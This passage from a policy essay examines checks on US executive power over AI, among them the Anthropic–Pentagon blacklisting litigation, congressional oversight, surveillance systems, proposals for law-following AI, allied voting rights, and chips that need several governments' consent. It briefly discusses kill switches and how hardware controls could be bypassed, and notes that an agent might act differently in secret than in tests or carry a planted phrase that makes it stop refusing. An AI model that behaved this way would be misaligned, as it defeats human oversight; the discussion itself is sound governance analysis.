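Critics object that all three ratings are matters of opinion. The conservative site Liberty Nation makes a partisan version of this argument in *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*. Andrew Little and Anne Meng make a more careful one in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found little global decline on measures that need less judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and suggested that experts might be reacting to alarming news coverage. V-Dem's use of several raters doesn't fully answer this, because averaging removes individual mistakes, but raters who all read the same newspapers could be wrong in the same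 direction. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the 2025 score, 0.51 to 0.62, doesn't account for that shared error either.

Dislike of Donald Trump can't fully explain the ratings, because the Bright Line Watch average rose seven points while he remained in office. Some of the public shares the professors' worry. In July, 32 per cent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats said that the country had unfair elections and weak checks on power. The ratings are probably right about the direction of change but much less reliable about its size.

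In the July survey, experts also gave, on average, an 8 per cent chance that by 2032 Americans would be unable to vote out their leaders, and a 27 per cent chance that the country would have tilted elections and weak checks. These forecasts can be roughly compared with the earlier example, in which a large American lead was better than a small one only if the chance of full backsliding was below a third. Whether the United States falls below that threshold depends on what counts as failure. The chance of the worst outcome alone is well below a third, but the combined chance of both outcomes is 35 per cent, just above it. However, the values in the example were invented, and Bright Line Watch says its experts have a record of "excess pessimism".

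### The courts and the Anthropic blacklisting

None of these ratings measures what happens when someone opposes how the executive wants to use AI. The Anthropic dispute is the clearest case so far. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but gave up most of its other restrictions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or treat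 it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation came a few days later.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the ban on 26 March and made the block permanent on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. The government officially justified its three actions with a four-page memo written after two of them. By the end of the case, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The day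 after the designation became final, the official who had called Anthropic hostile emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, saying that "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement in wartime (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had been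 far more critical of Hegseth at the May hearing than her two colleagues, both Trump appointees (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the wider ban and the boycott remain blocked.

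The government has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington. It objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Lin accepted much of this, since she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but she ruled out using the whole federal government to ruin a company for saying no.

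The argument is weaker where the law is out of date. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Federal agencies can, for example, buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A person would need weeks to piece together one citizen's life from those records, but a language model could do it for millions. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would permit much of this until Congress or the courts prohibited it.

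Both courts decided how the government could treat a company that wouldn't help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither decided whether the government may use AI for those purposes, so another supplier could do that work without violating either ruling.

The most encouraging fact in the case may be that the executive obeyed the court. Lin noted in August that the government had been following her first order for more than five months. Judges have no troops to enforce their orders, and a president who ignored them would have gone well beyond anything in this dispute. Lawyers are still worried about the wider trend. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a survey in which federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors rated the rule of law lower than at any time in at least a decade.

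### Whether companies can hold the line

Anthropic could fight the sanctions because it had a large commercial business to fall back on and many allies. Retired military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in its support, and so did civil liberties groups (ACLU and CDT, *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026). Even so, the company estimated that the sanctions would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer, or one that sold mainly to the government, might have given in.

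Anthropic's refusal also restrained the government less than the size of the fight suggests. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also couldn't enforce its restrictions, because it couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

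A company therefore has most influence before it delivers a model. It can train the model to refuse certain orders, and it can decline to build a version that obeys them or decline to sell. After delivery to a classified network, the company depends on the customer's honesty. If all the leading companies insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace any of them, though it could still run an open-weight model on its own computers.

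### Congress and the midterms

Congress has wider powers than any company. It can refuse money for a programme, compel testimony and change the law. In 2025 and 2026, when the president's party controlled both houses, Congress did little of this. Freedom House cited congressional gridlock as one reason for lowering the American score, and V-Dem's experts thought Congress had become less likely to investigate wrongdoing by the executive.

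On 3 November 2026 voters had the chance to replace members of Congress, but many observers doubted the election would be fair. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), published the day before, described "a tilted field". It reported that states had redrawn districts for party advantage, the federal government had collected voter data and run error-prone citizenship checks, and armed agents had questioned voters. In *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere in the midterms* (Rakich, 2026), the experts thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

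American elections are hard to manipulate from Washington because more than 10,000 local jurisdictions run them. According to America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), about 99 per cent of voters would cast a paper ballot or leave a paper record, every state would audit its results, and courts had blocked most of the federal government's attempts to change how people vote.

Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. This is good evidence, of the kind Little and Meng prefer, that the governing party had not captured the electoral system, since it would not otherwise have lost so badly. But a wide margin can also hide an unfair advantage. If redrawn districts and harassment of voters were worth a few percentage points, they would not have mattered this time but might in a close presidential election.

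The new Congress may take up AI early. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. A committee could ask for the Pentagon's AI contracts, the records behind the June cut-off of foreign access, or the error rates of software that immigration officers use. Congress could also attach conditions to next year's defence budget, which a president would find harder to veto than a separate bill.

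An administration can delay congressional oversight for years by refusing to answer. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

### Inspectors general, agencies and the people who carry out orders

A committee can ask good questions only if somebody inside the government has noticed a problem, and that used to be the job of inspectors general. Each large department has one, who can demand documents and must report to Congress. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them in one night. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she didn't reinstate them, partly because he could have given the notice and fired them again.

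The administration also weakened the oversight bodies closest to AI surveillance. Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to act. The Department of Homeland Security closed most of its civil rights office in March 2025. In 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the legal protections that had kept presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies at will. Three-quarters or more of Bright Line Watch's experts consider that decision a threat to democracy. The decision matters for AI because agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, regulate the companies that make the models. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), a new quarterly review, puts government accountability and media freedom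 in its most serious category. It rates elections one step better, as "under pressure".

Some of this loss is recoverable. Congress has its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office, whom the president can't direct, and a new president could appoint independent inspectors. But an office that has lost its experienced staff takes years to rebuild, and nobody can go back and inspect a system as it ran in 2025.

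Ordinary officials and soldiers are a less formal check, because a president needs them to carry out orders. About 300,000 people left the federal civil service in 2025, and a rule issued early in 2026 would make it easier to fire tens of thousands of the remaining employees who work on policy. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal, including orders to use a new weapon.

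None of this required AI, and there is no public evidence that the administration has replaced reluctant soldiers or officials with obedient software. But such a replacement could let a leader seize power without accomplices, and the executive itself wrote most of the rules against it. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can change it or grant exceptions because Congress didn't write it.

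### Immigration, policing and surveillance

At home, the government has used AI most visibly in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that combines records from several sources to help the agency choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photo of someone's face with government databases. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his staff that officers could treat a match as conclusive even if the person produced an American birth certificate.

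In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media so it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Academic groups sued that month over the wider campaign to deport pro-Palestinian students and scholars, and in September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the campaign violated the First Amendment. By then many foreign academics had deleted posts or stopped speaking in public, which the ruling couldn't undo.

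Face matching and text search require far less compute than a frontier cluster provides, so moving frontier compute to other countries would do almost nothing to protect the people these systems target. But these uses are evidence of how well American institutions supervise AI that is much simpler than future systems will be.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems in six countries. The researchers chose systems from different kinds of regime that clearly used AI, served surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and had enough public documentation in English. The American example was Flock Safety's network of cameras that read number plates. The others were Britain's facial recognition vans, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, Russia's Sfera and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that Chinese police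 use in Xinjiang. The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the initial idea to testing, oversight and its current state.

They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected these features to vary a good deal between the two. Police or security agencies reused administrative data collected for other purposes, the law did little to deter misuse, and human reviewers often failed to follow the procedures meant to keep them in charge.

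The most useful finding is that a fragmented system can escape oversight as easily as a centralised one. A system under direct executive control, especially a military one, may face no formal outside review. When dozens of agencies and a private company share a system, each can say another is responsible.

Flock, for example, rents cameras to local police forces, which decide how to use them and can let other forces search their records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media found that local officers had run thousands of searches related to immigration, some as favours to federal agents, although ICE had no contract with Flock. Cameras that town councils had approved for finding stolen cars had become part of a national tracking network for ICE, although no single official had decided that ICE should have one.

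Six cases can't show how common this is. Sania and her colleagues also picked systems controversial enough to be well documented, and they deliberately set aside differences in scale and impact. A network of number-plate readers differs greatly on both from the Xinjiang platform, which has helped police to select people for detention. In a democracy people can also find out how these systems are used and object. Illinois forbids sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, and when its officials discovered in August 2025 that Flock had let federal border agents search Illinois records, the company paused its federal pilot programmes.

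Federalism protects elections well, because someone who wanted to steal one would have to corrupt many local offices at once. It is a weaker check on surveillance, since a federal agency needs only one cooperative police force with access to all the other forces' data.

States have also begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable models. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires them to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July against barring states from regulating AI, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws like California's may give the public early warning of a dangerous model, but they can't control how the Pentagon uses one.

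### The White House Accord

The administration has its own plan for overseeing AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors will at first have no common standard to audit against.

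Good auditors would still be valuable. With access to unreleased systems, they might notice that a company had pulled far ahead or that a model had secret loyalties. Outsiders have few other ways to discover either.

The accord checks companies, but allies and civil libertarians worry about a president misusing AI. Whether the accord helps with that depends largely on who reads the audits. If Congress and the public do, they will know more about what AI can do and who controls it. If the findings go only to the White House, a president will learn which company has the strongest unreleased model and where each company is vulnerable, while everyone who might restrain him learns nothing. The accord would then mainly give the president a way to influence the companies.

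The companies' commitments are also less voluntary when the government can do them so much damage. The Commerce Department can stop a company's foreign sales with one letter, and the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from all Pentagon contractors. Anthropic accepted the December deadline while still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. A company in this position might hesitate to refuse a request that went beyond the written commitments. A court may have no explicit threat to review, and the companies have no obvious grounds for appeal because no statute defines their duties.

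Recent history suggests such arrangements last only as long as the president who made them wants. Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and that October he ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. The accord probably places a modest check on the companies and gives the president some influence over them, until Congress legally requires the auditors to report to someone other than the president.

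### Checks that take weeks and checks that take years

How useful each check is depends partly on how much AI changes before the check takes effect. If effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a chip stoppage, it grows by a factor of 5.6^(*t*/365) over *t* days. The last column applies this rate to the time each check took.

| Check | Time taken | Growth in effective compute over that time |
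|---|---|---|
| Political and commercial pressure to end the June cut-off | 18 days | 1.1x |
| First court order against the ban on Anthropic | 27 days | 1.1x |
| Final ruling against the ban | 6 months | 2.3x |
| Appeals court ruling on the other designation | 200 days | 2.6x |
| New Congress after Trump's second inauguration | Almost 2 years | 29x |
| McGahn's testimony after the House subpoena | Just over 2 years | 39x |

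The gap between the first two rows and the last two is enormous, although effective compute isn't the same as capability and McGahn's case predates the current boom. Even the middle rows are slow by the industry's standards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that on 6 March the Pentagon gave its staff at most 180 days to remove Claude. That period ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. By the time Lin issued her final judgment, the government was already talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a much stronger model than the ones they had argued over in February.

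The fast checks can temporarily block a decision, but they rarely settle what the government may do with AI. That takes a statute, a Supreme Court ruling or a different president. Bright Line Watch's experts expect their rating to fall to 49 by 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins the 2028 election, and to rise to 67 under another Republican or 72 under a Democrat. At the same rate of growth, effective compute would increase about 40-fold between December 2026 and the inauguration in January 2029.

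Fast checks also work only when somebody knows what is happening and has the right to sue. Trump announced the ban on Anthropic on social media, so the company's lawyers could respond immediately. If the government secretly used AI on a classified network, nobody would have both the knowledge and the right to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the journalists, lawyers and activists who brought it couldn't prove that the government had watched them. Inspectors general and the privacy board are meant to find such programmes from the inside, but they are among the checks that Trump has weakened most.

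Allies have even less protection. Their citizens don't vote in American elections, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment. If the US cut off a German ministry's AI model because the ministry had criticised the president, the ministry could not win the way Anthropic did in California. It would have to hope that an American company sued for its own reasons, as Legion LegalTech did in June.

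## Rules that could bind the leading state in advance

A German ministry in that position would be safer if the United States had already accepted limits that no president could lift alone. Supporters of concentrating compute could then answer much of the criticism, because their plan would depend less on who won the next election. Proposed limits range from ordinary statutes to chips that need foreign approval to run. The table compares who would enforce each one against the leading state, how quickly they could do so, and what a hostile administration could do in response.

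| Proposal | Who enforces it | How fast | Under a hostile administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons and bought data | American courts, once somebody finds a breach | Weeks to years | Weak, unless a court holds an off-switch |
| Equal access to AI in disputes with the government | The judge in the case | During the case | Fairly good, but only for people in legal proceedings |
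| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The AI system | At once | Good until officials retrain or replace it |
| A US-led allied AI project | Mostly Washington | No set time | Weak, though allies can leave |
| Chips that need several governments' consent | The chips | At once | Good until someone bypasses them |
| Democratic conditions for coalition members | The other members | Years | Weak if the members need the leader |

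### Why the time to bargain is early

Washington is easiest to bind while it still needs something from its allies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement brings it supplies, money and reassurance from allies worth 30 points, and that it loses 10 points by giving up some freedom of action. It would sign. A few years later, its lead is much larger. It needs its allies less, so the agreement brings only 10 points, and it could do more without the limits, so it now loses 40 by accepting them. At that point it would gain 30 points by breaking the agreement.

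Allies can anticipate this, so a promise is worth little to them unless Washington would lose more than those 30 points by breaking it. Economists call this a commitment problem. Allies have to build in the penalty at the start, because Washington will have no reason to accept one later.

American parties face a milder version of this uncertainty. Neither knows who will be president after January 2029, so a Democratic Congress and a Republican president might both want to restrain whoever wins the election. They might find it easier to agree on a law that took effect on inauguration day. A party that expected to keep the presidency for a long time would lose interest in such a law.

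### Amodei's safeguards for Americans

Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes four changes to American law. First, fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, would be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. To ensure this, a court or legal panel might hold an off-switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Second, the government could not use such weapons inside the United States, even for policing. Third, it could no longer get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from brokers. Fourth, anyone facing a prosecution, regulatory order or similar action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

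The last proposal is the easiest to enforce because the person it benefits is already before a judge, who can pause the case until the government complies. Nobody has to uncover a secret programme first. But Amodei suggests adding this right to the Administrative Procedure Act, among other places, and Congress exempted nearly all export decisions from that act's usual procedures. A company that received an is-informed letter might therefore get no help from a right added there.

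A ban on using autonomous weapons at home would probably work like the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which restricts the use of the army for policing. Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, but a federal judge did not rule until September that the government had broken the act, and an appeals court paused the ruling within days. A judge who could switch the weapons off could act much faster, but only after somebody had reported the problem. Weapons that stopped working unless a court regularly renewed its permission would be safer, because delay would then hurt the government rather than its targets. The executive would still buy and maintain the weapons, though, and might secretly order some without this safeguard.

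In April 2024 the House passed a bill to close the data-broker loophole, but the Senate never voted on it. A ban would be hard to enforce against an intelligence agency whose purchases are secret. It would work better if it also punished the sellers, who have no official immunity and whose employees might reveal the sales.

These measures mainly protect people in the United States. Allies would gain indirectly, since a president who can't crush the opposition still has to face voters. But none of the four measures limits how the US government may treat a foreign customer.

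### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Most laws work by punishing people who break them, which does little to restrain software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should build government AI agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which serve their boss and obey the law only to keep the boss out of trouble.

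One of their examples is a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it isn't legally a person. Suing the staff won't work either, because the agent deceived them. In states where the government itself is immune, the prisoner then has no way to get compensation.

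Penalties are a weak check even on human officials. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point to immunity, possible pardons and employers who pay officials' damages. O'Keefe et al. would therefore require AI agents to score high enough on a test before the government could use them in work such as policing, intelligence or running prisons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make this requirement a condition of funding.

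The main advantage of an AI agent that refuses unlawful orders is speed, because it refuses as soon as someone gives the order. Legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle, since an OpenAI model was earning A+ grades on law school exams by 2025. It is harder to be sure that an agent will behave as lawfully in secret as it does in a test, or that nobody has planted a hidden phrase that makes it stop refusing.

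Someone also has to decide what the law means. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal interpretations as controlling. An agent that followed this rule would do whatever the president's lawyers had approved. Developers could instead train it to predict what a court would decide, an approach the workshop discussed. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan expect a challenge on the grounds that Congress was intruding on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good answers, but want the argument to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court favours broad executive power.

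Law-following AI would protect a country much better against a self-coup than against executive aggrandizement. It would refuse to arrest legislators on their way to a vote, but it would help draft a bill adding friendly judges to the highest court, because the bill is legal. It would then follow the enlarged court's rulings. It would also write a lawful letter cutting off an ally.

A hostile administration might be able to replace the law-following system with an open-weight model that lacks this restraint, without changing the law, if Congress failed to notice or act. A funding condition would at least give Congress's auditors a requirement to check.

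### Giving allies a vote

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would share the cost of the largest frontier AI training runs. He bases it on the F-35 fighter programme, which America led and several allies helped to pay for. He compares the allied project with a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria, and ranks it first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility.

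The difficulty is choosing a voting rule. If every member has to agree, any one of them can stop the project. If each state has one vote, the allies can outvote the United States, which supplies most of the compute. Votes could also depend partly on financial contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. Belfield thinks each system risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide and only consult the others. Allies could object or leave, but a government that left would abandon much of what it had paid for, because the data centres would be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security.

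Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a more equal version. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would therefore need support from allies with about 15 per cent of the total votes, nearly a third of the allied share.

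This gives allies a check on major American initiatives, but they could never order Washington to stop something, because even voting together they would have only 48 per cent. To stop it, they would have to rely on physical control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Will MacAskill's longer version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, makes it a central aim to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

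A president might also withdraw from an AI treaty. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO in December 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, but that law could not make a reluctant president share a model with an ally, just as the NATO law can't make a president defend one.

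### Chips that need several governments' consent

Belfield also describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it with a cryptographic signature. The chips could also require regularly renewed certificates, like the allied codes described earlier, because a president could misuse a model that was already trained.

Requiring everyone's consent brings back the problem of gridlock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers requiring a supermajority instead, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

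To illustrate the trade-off, suppose Washington needs the consent of some or all of four allies to start a training run. Each ally has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an ordinary run and a 20 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to approve an abusive one.

| Allied approvals needed | Chance of blocking an ordinary run | Chance of approving an abusive run |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | 0.05% | 18% |
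| Three of four | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| All four | 19% | 0.2% |

The calculation that makes three of four look like a sensible compromise assumes that allies decide independently, but a president could threaten all of them at once with tariffs or the loss of military protection.

The technology isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds hardware controls feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice", and warns that governments can impose them only while chipmaking remains concentrated.

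Older chips would stay outside the system. If American purchases double every year and chips last five years, as in the earlier example of a chip stoppage, controlled chips would make up 77 per cent of American compute two years after their introduction. The older chips still running would provide 90 per cent as much compute as the country had when controlled chips were introduced. Each year of delay therefore leaves a larger stock of chips that no ally can restrain.

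The likely order of adoption makes this worse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that Washington might first require such controls in countries with restricted access to American chips. Governments could later extend them to the data centres of the leading AI companies. America's customers would accept limits years before America did, and by then its lead might be large enough for it to refuse them.

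Even a finished system would have weak points. The data centres would be on American soil, and an American company such as Nvidia would probably write the software that controls the chips. A president could order the company to issue an update that removed the restriction, unless allies held part of the key needed to approve updates. Engineers might also tamper with the chips directly, but they would have to alter a great many, and allies might notice when requests for certificates stopped arriving.

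### The EU and Hungary

The coalition that Amodei wants would impose democratic conditions on its members. The European Union has tried to enforce similar conditions through Article 7 of its treaty, which lets the other members suspend a country's voting rights for a serious breach of the EU's values. The EU has begun this procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Neither case reached the sanctions stage (Genovese 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*).

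Sanctions under the EU's Article 7 require unanimity among the other members, and for years Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other from them. Ministers had held eight hearings on Hungary by May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland's *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* (2025). They took no decisive step because too few governments supported one, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks*.

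Voters replaced both governments. The EU closed the Polish case in 2024, after Donald Tusk's coalition had replaced the governing party. In Hungary, Péter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán in April 2026, after Orbán's 16 years in power. The Hungarian case remains open. In December, Socialist members of the European Parliament were still demanding further reforms before they would end it, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

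The EU had more leverage through money, partly because it could freeze some funds without unanimity. The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings* reports that soon after Magyar took office, the EU said it would release more than €16 billion if his reforms stayed on track. The freeze may have helped turn voters against Orbán, though many had other reasons. Orbán had leverage too. The European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* records members' complaint that Hungary used its veto on other decisions to extract concessions on the rule of law.

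Hungary produces about 1 per cent of the EU's output and has long received more from the EU budget than it pays in. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and would supply the coalition's main benefit. The EU could not suspend Hungary in eight years, the length of two US presidential terms, so a compute coalition is very unlikely to suspend the United States by the same method.

A coalition could at least reverse the default under Article 7, which requires countries to agree before anything happens to the accused. Members could instead agree that certain benefits, such as priority access to allied chipmaking equipment, expire each year unless a majority renews them. A government that wanted to protect a backsliding ally would then need a majority, whereas under Article 7 it can block action by withholding its own vote.

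Members would still need a test of democracy. A rule requiring every member to keep V-Dem's rating as a liberal democracy would have forced the coalition to act against the United States in 2026, while a rule based on Freedom House's "Free" rating would not have. Governments that depended on American chips would have a strong reason to prefer the Freedom House test.

### Why Washington might agree anyway

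Leading states sometimes accept limits, usually to get something they can't easily take. Belfield thinks Washington would gain allied money, equipment, energy and talent in return. If it refused to share control, allies could put some of those resources into their own project, which would slow the American one relative to China.

Sharing control might also reassure rivals. The Chinese government would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if the project's managers had to persuade several allies to take part. Members would also have to tell one another about planned training runs and test results, and they could pass some of that information to Beijing.

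Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States backed an American-led global satellite system, partly to win foreign support in its contest with the Soviet Union. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the ownership and votes in the resulting organisation, Intelsat, but the permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

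But other countries' use of satellites had grown by then, so America's partners negotiated the permanent terms from a stronger position. With AI, the partners' position could weaken over time. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends an interim agreement among democracies, with permanent terms to follow. An interim agreement would be easier to sign, but allies might have to negotiate the permanent terms just as the United States stopped needing their help. Allies would be safer if the interim limits stayed in force until everyone agreed on a replacement.

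World trade law shows that such rules can restrain the leading state for a time. George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel in March 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal. The EU prepared to retaliate, and Bush dropped the tariffs in December 2003. The process was slow, but it worked against the world's largest economy. However, the WTO could not appoint appeal judges without American consent, and Washington blocked appointments until the appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019.

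Limits on AI would probably last longer if they also applied to China. If both countries used chips that needed outside approval, a president who removed the American restrictions would have to expect Beijing to remove its own. That threat would deter a president only while China was close behind. If the US had the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for, a president might decide he could ignore it.
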